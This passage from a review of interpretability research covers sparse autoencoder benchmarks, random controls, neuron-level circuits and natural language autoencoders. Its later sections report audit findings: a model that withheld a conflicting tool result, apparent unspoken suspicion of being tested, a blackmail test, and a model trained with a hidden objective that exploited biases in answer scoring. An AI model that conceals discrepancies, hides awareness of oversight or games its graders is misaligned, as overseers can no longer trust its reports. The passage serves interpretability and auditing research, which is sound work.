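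Some methods also receive information that others do not. LatDefuse, for example, corrects wrong answers by adjusting latents until the model produces the right one, so someone has to supply the right answer first. This shows that changing latents can correct an error, but the task is much easier than noticing and fixing one unaided.

Finally, the size of a gain can depend on the wording of the prompt. In one study, researchers strengthened a group of sentiment latents while Gemma 2 2B classified film reviews. The model's F1 score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one wording and from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. A paper that reported only the first wording would show a gain about 12 times as large as one that reported only the second.

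Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and trying a direction taken straight from the activations before using an SAE to steer a model. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers can use the same dictionary to explore many questions. They also propose an experiment to separate the value of the dictionary from the skill of the people using it. Researchers would give SAEs and simpler methods the same labels and amount of tuning, and separately vary how they choose latents and when the system intervenes.

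## Random controls and the reliability of SAE benchmarks

An SAE could perform worse than a linear probe and still correctly describe what a model represents. Researchers usually support the claim that an SAE does this with its scores for reconstruction, automated interpretation and probing. Starting in 2025, several groups tested these metrics on SAEs that should score badly, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps on networks with random weights.

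### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) For each size, they compared the trained model with:

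- the model as it was before training
- two versions with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones, one of which kept the trained embeddings
- a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the model had no consistent information about the text

Each latent's interpretability score came from giving a language model the latent's description and some texts with marked tokens, then asking whether the marks were on the tokens that activate the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random models had overlapping scores, and the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also similar for trained and random models. The interpretability scores of trained and random models differed more at the smallest model sizes.

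Loss recovered doesn't allow a fair comparison between SAEs for random and trained transformers. A random transformer predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes little difference to its loss.

In the trained model, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers, whereas in the random models they still fired on only one or a few. All nine of the published examples from random models respond to a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark". A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a similar point, adding that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring method. Single-token latents are easy to describe, as Bricken and colleagues had found with their shuffled model. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many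 different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

A random network can have sparse structure because its input does. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where *z* is a list of mostly zero strengths and the columns of *D* are directions. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* produces

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same and only the directions have changed, so an SAE may still recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLP layers make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more. Their result means that a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

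### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use artificial activations to test whether SAEs recover true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding together an average of 20 of them at varying strengths. They favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

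When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. The order of recovery fits the atomic-feature theory, in which common features get their own latents first.

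The synthetic data are more crowded than a typical language model's activations. They have one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160 has one active latent for every 14. But TopK's recovery was nearly perfect when the features were equally frequent, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs did worse. TopK's success may depend on setting *k* correctly. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

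*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about two thirds of them belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs always have fewer latents than there are true features.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, which matched the activity of their features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974. Every feature in this data is a single direction, so the SAEs' errors can't be due to circles or other curved structures. Some errors are unavoidable for a dictionary this small because hedging lowers its reconstruction error, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard that as the problem designers need to solve.

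Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matching pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the remaining error. They had the best reconstructions but poor latents. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, evidently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data.

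Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose main comparison did not include TopK. TopK came first and Matryoshka came last. The two studies used different settings and somewhat different measures of recovery. Synthetic data can show that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, but it does not yet show which design is best.

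### Frozen SAEs on real activations

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction is random and fixed. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the vectors that determine what activates each latent are random and fixed. The activation thresholds and the decoder directions can still change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

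If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, fully trained SAEs should score much higher than the random controls. In the paper's summary, the controls scored about the same as the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents at a word such as "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan but still give its language as French.

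These figures come from different controls. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder and the editing score to the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs, are less even:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
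| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing tests, so with five latents the soft-frozen SAE loses over a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. It is too strong to say that the controls as a group match trained SAEs. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing, and in all 30 comparisons on explained variance.

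The editing score also has a high floor. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One control for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE, so near-equal scores in that layer mean very little. In the Gemma layer shown above, the soft-frozen SAE's equal score of 0.72 is well above the floor, so it does cast doubt on the test.

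### What a soft-frozen SAE can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that directions move little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. They calculate that any given feature has effectively no chance of lying within reach of one of the 73,728 latents, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must be combining nearly random directions.

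However, the calculation counts a feature as within reach only if a latent can match it exactly. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Let *r* be a latent's random starting direction and *f* the direction of a feature, perpendicular to *r*. The latent can then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So training can move every latent a long way towards any feature. Several latents can also share a feature. If four do, and their random parts are perpendicular to each other, the sum of their directions has a similarity of 0.83 with *f*.

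The encoder is also completely free, so it can learn exactly when a feature is present. Automated interpretation and probing depend only on when a latent fires and how strongly, not on its direction, so a soft-frozen SAE with high scores may have learned real features. The same is true of the frozen decoder, whose encoder is equally free. The frozen encoder is therefore the more informative control for these two scores, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score of 0.638 is partly due to selection, since the best of 73,728 random latents will match many concepts fairly well by chance.

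Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves less room to learn, because the largest possible similarity with a perpendicular feature falls from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, while the single-latent probing score hardly changed, at 0.637. The editing score is still high for directions this close to random, so doubt about that test remains despite the objection.

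Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the study. Korznikov and colleagues revised it to say that they are criticising current evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs, and the evidence supports little more than that criticism.

### What SAEBench measures

The probing and editing tests come from a benchmark that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, created because most researchers judged new designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. It has eight scores:

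| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the model and measure its predictions. |
| Automated interpretation | Use a latent's description to predict which texts activate it. |
| Sparse probing | Detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the best one, two or five latents. |
| Absorption | Look for tokens on which a first-letter latent fails to fire fully and others take over. |
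| RAVEL | Change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone. |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to biology texts, then test hazardous biology and general knowledge. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data where two properties always coincide, ablate the latents for the unwanted one and measure the improvement. |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train a probe for each of several classes, ablate the latents for one class and check that only its probe gets worse. |

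SCR automates SHIFT, the method that removed a profession classifier's reliance on gender. SCR ranks latents by their effect on a probe instead of having a person read through them.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of other designs. This was the main evidence that better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better latents in a real model, but it depends on how reliable those five scores are.

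### An audit of the scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined most of these scores. It left out unlearning and absorption, and added sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five.

A benchmark should give the same SAE the same score each time. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated the smallest difference between two single-run scores that would be reliable at the 95% level. That difference is about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores.

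| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. These figures also matter for interpreting the frozen controls. On single-latent probing, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.03, which is too small for the standard test to detect reliably from one run of each. Averaging three runs helps, but finding no difference with a noisy test is weak evidence that there is none.

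A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also adapted three tests to SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Among 35 SAEs, those whose latDelays' directions more closely matched the true ones generally scored higher on sparse probing, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks about features the SAEs were expected to learn. However, when the probe used 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy, so the test could not distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

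The other two tests did much worse. TPP had no correlation with recovery when it ablated 10 latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features.

SCR and TPP also failed on a real model. Chanin scored four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at 28 points during training. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that SAEs get worse as they learn. Even with 10 latents ablated, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score. Two of the five scores on which Matryoshka SAEs came first are therefore doubtful, but their much lower absorption rate doesn't depend on SCR or TPP.

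Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare designs that differ only slightly. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in their number of nested levels, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures varied more between variants than chance would explain. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which the synthetic tests had shown to predict recovery poorly. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. On many of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a developer who trained each variant once would be choosing largely by luck.

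Overall, sae-probes was the most reliable score, probably because it averages over so many datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation. It measures how well a few latents detect already labelled concepts, which ordinary probes do better. It is a good way to compare SAEs but weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. The audit of training and of similar SAEs also covers only one language model.

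### Are the most active latents the clearest?

Most benchmarks average over latents and give each the same weight. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argued that the latents which account for most of the activity should count for more, because they dominate any explanation built from the SAE. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total:

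dominance of latent i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

They averaged this over inputs and divided each dictionary's latents into quarters by the result. They then gave a language model a latent's description and three texts, on which the latent had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the texts by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time for latents in the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

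The difference is small but fairly consistent, appearing in 65% of SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 percentage points) and TopK (5.1) SAEs, and was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. The difference also remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire about equally often.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but they rank latents by activation rather than by effect on the output. The two rankings can differ a lot, as in the Kobe Bryant example.

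Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. The most dominant quarter had 1.64 times the average number of links to latents with a similar direction. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to an activation raised the logit of "aim" by about the same amount, a similarity that their labels don't suggest.

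The ordering test may be more useful than the main result. For each of 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang wrote an incorrect description that swapped the texts with high and medium activation. Their test identified the correct description for all 80 features. Tests that only check whether a latent fires identified it for at most 22, because the swapped description still correctly predicts when the latent fires.

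### What a convincing test would need

The right controls depend on the claim being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that random language models and random SAE components rule out different explanations for a good score. A random language model shows what an SAE can find when the model has learned nothing, while an SAE with frozen random components shows what scores are possible when the dictionary has learned less.

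Suppose a researcher claims that a latent represents a plural subject, and that the model uses it to choose the verb form. The description should predict the latent's activation on new sentences, including hard ones that begin "The girl that the teachers see", where the plural noun is not the subject of the main verb. The researcher should then look for the best latent in a frozen SAE and in an SAE for a randomised model, using the same labels and amount of searching. The original latent should score higher than both, by more than the score varies between runs.

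Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their controls on the same data as any new design, using several seeds, and reporting the gap on each score separately. Claims that latents reappear across runs also need a random control. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that with too little training compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while directions from different runs are barely more similar than those of random dictionaries.

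Testing the claim about the verb requires an intervention. The researcher could set the latent to a value it takes in a real plural sentence, keep the SAE's error term unchanged, and check that the verb changes but unrelated predictions do not. An equally large change in a random direction should not have this effect.

A successful edit can still mislead, because it may change the answer through a route the model does not otherwise use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which a direction had two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Changing the activation along the combined direction transferred the signal from the first part to the second and so changed the answer. To rule this out, the researcher would also have to trace how the plural signal reaches the verb in the unedited model.

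## Neurons and written descriptions as other ways to read activations

Researchers trained SAEs because the neurons of language models seemed unreadable. In 2026, several groups reported that neurons in current models are much easier to interpret than previously thought. If so, a learned dictionary may be unnecessary. Anthropic researchers tried a different alternative to SAEs, an autoencoder that describes each activation in sentences instead of latents.

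### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues could account for most of Gemma 2 2B's subject-verb agreement with about 500 latents and error terms, but needed about 50,000 neurons to account for half of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, attributes this kind of gap to two choices in earlier work.

The size of a circuit depends partly on what counts as a neuron. Earlier studies scored the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Scoring the neurons themselves, before this mixing, made circuits for Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

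The other is the attribution method. In most current models, a neuron's value is a product of two factors:

neuron = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

Here *x* is the layer's input, and *g* and *u* are learned vectors. The first factor, the gate, is close to zero when *g · x* is well below zero. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can have large positive or large negative activations.

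Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the sigmoid, the attention weights and the rescaling steps as constants. If the sigmoid is 1, g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, the neuron's value is their product, 6. Gradient × input would give scores that total 12, because it counts the product twice, as in the x₁ · x₂ example. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the scores add up to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten.

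With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced Llama's verb agreement almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had still done somewhat worse than circuits built from Llama Scope latents, but now they matched them, even though the latent circuits could include error terms. On two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to Gemma Scope latents.

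This comparison uses the same models and task, and it weakens the claim that small circuits require a learned dictionary. But it covers only four sentence templates, with 40 test pairs for each.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder latents in Claude. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. However, choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand could make the explanation look neater than the full set would support, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete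 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, because each could play unrelated roles in other texts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire addresses this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the vision model whose neuron for cat faces and car fronts became a standard example of polysemanticity.

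Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. This is the essay's best evidence, since superposition predicts that smaller networks will instead store *unrelated* things together.

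The essay also reinterprets a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 and that introduced the idea of superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, and later neurons seemed likely to recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B:

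- about 90% of poles have one main job
- about 7% have two related jobs
- 2% to 4% are not yet understood

Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures come from a neuron gradually extending its role. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that counts as one job depends partly on the definition. The count of a neuron's jobs also depends on the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

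Even if the estimates are right, they do not settle whether language models use superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas, and Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron calculation had already shown that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Superposition is also possible without polysemantic neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, each with its own output vector, but its residual stream has only 12,288 dimensions. Unless most neurons repeat a small number of directions, their output vectors must overlap, however clear each neuron's function is. Most SAEs are trained on the residual stream, so the original reason for using SAEs there would remain even if neurons were readable.

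### Sparse and predictable, in one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supported the essay with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in this model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other components drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

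AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

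These results are much better than in 2023, when a blind rating by Bricken and colleagues gave neurons a median score of 0 out of 14 and latents a median of 12. But a description can pass the detection test without covering everything that activates a selective neuron, because random text rarely activates it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their clearest results concern strong activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most relevant to a concept were consistently polysemantic, although different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation.

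The sparsity result also depends on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep for the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

SAEs keep far fewer units, often tens or hundreds per layer, but they can also lose much more. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with SAE reconstructions from Cunningham and colleagues raised the loss by about 15%. Later SAEs are better, so a fair comparison would plot loss against the number of units for both.

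inneratom-ai raised two further doubts about the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that processes every token untouched. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token.

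testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a reasonable request, because a safety researcher needs descriptions that hold on inputs nobody anticipated.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most earlier work described neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron adds its value times a fixed output vector, *w*, so describing the neuron this way means finding out what *w* does to the model's output.

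To read *w*, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) sets out how to build the lens for a layer:

1. Take the activation after that layer at one token, and the final activation at the same token or a later one.
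2. Calculate the gradient of every entry of the final activation with respect to every entry of the earlier one. These gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over many texts and pairs of tokens to get a single matrix, *J*.

The readout for a token is then

score = (token's output vector) · (Jw)

Suppose the score for "John" is −3. If the neuron has a value of −2, it adds −2w, which raises the logit of "John" by roughly 6.

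One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct works in this negative direction. It adds "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but what it writes has a single function, which its automated description doesn't mention.

Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They report that:

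- a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases
- a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers
- making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact

The last result suggests that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

These results depend on how well the lens works. Barez and colleagues point out that it reads single tokens, gives noisy results in early layers and mostly reflects the model's output in late ones. It could therefore miss a second concept that no single token expresses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and learns to combine the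 matrices, mostly by discarding the bad clusters.

The 1% figure also doesn't measure the problem that led researchers to SAEs. Someone monitoring a model for password cracking cannot tell from the "John" neuron whether a text is about hacking or the Bible. Consistent with this concern, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons did beat keyword and similarity searches, and they require no training or labels.

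Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge rather than remove it.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses written text where an SAE uses latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. As with an SAE, the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

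An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise short texts, focusing on what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance.

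Reinforcement learning then improves the verbaliser. For one activation, it might write three descriptions whose reconstructions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Training makes descriptions like the third, which has the lowest error, more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser moves from its starting point. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

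The loss does not require a description to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code, such as using word order to encode numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

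Descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although one score rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original prompt would probably do well on all five, so these tests are useful for tracking an NLA's progress but do not show that it beats other methods.

### One wrong tool result, read three ways

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The researchers examined this case with an NLA and an attribution graph. The row for token scores shows what one would expect from a contrastive method that compares 491 with 492.

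| Method | Output | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores (expected) | Positive scores for the numbers in the question, a negative score for the tool's "492" | The question outweighed the tool result |
| Latents in an attribution graph | "Ends in 91" active on the question, "ends in 92" active on the tool result | Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and attended to it more strongly than to the result |
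| NLA | Sentences about a precalculated 491, with references to deception and incorrectness at the reported answer | The same mechanism, and possibly that Claude registered the conflict |

Token scores would not show when Claude calculated 491. The latents do, but someone has to label them and follow the graph. The NLA's account is the easiest to read and the only one that mentions deception, but that claim is also the hardest to check. The references to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as Claude noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

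### When the text says more than the activation

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

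A verbaliser is a full language model, so its description of an activation may include plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE's encoder is a simple calculation, with little capacity to add such information. Readers can check a verbaliser's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they can't check its claims about the model's beliefs this way.

The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another test, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description, rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme in a poem about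 half the time.

They also used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted, and in seven of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, two of 50 transcripts (4%) were counted, and both were about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if it tracks real suspicion.

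The percentages do not estimate how strongly Claude believed it was being tested. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly voiced suspicion, probably because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

The most direct comparison with SAEs used a version of the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's earlier auditing exercise. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems scoring AI answers have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it exploited those biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text at the same layer and gave them to AI agents auditing the model. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had latents for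 individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This is a practical advantage, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. A description that mentions scoring biases might draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the scoring system. The NLA's benefit also depended on what else the agents could search. Agents with access to all the training data looked mainly at the later stages of training, which did not include the invented documents, and the NLA raised their success rate. Agents limited to the pretraining data, which contained the documents, often found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA did not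 help them further.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and reading each activation requires generating about 500 tokens of text. Reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE or a linear probe may need little enough compute to run on far more. Smaller NLAs need less compute but may miss more. Neuronpedia hosts one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that handles simple concepts surprisingly well, but its team could not reproduce the finding that a model plans its rhymes in advance.
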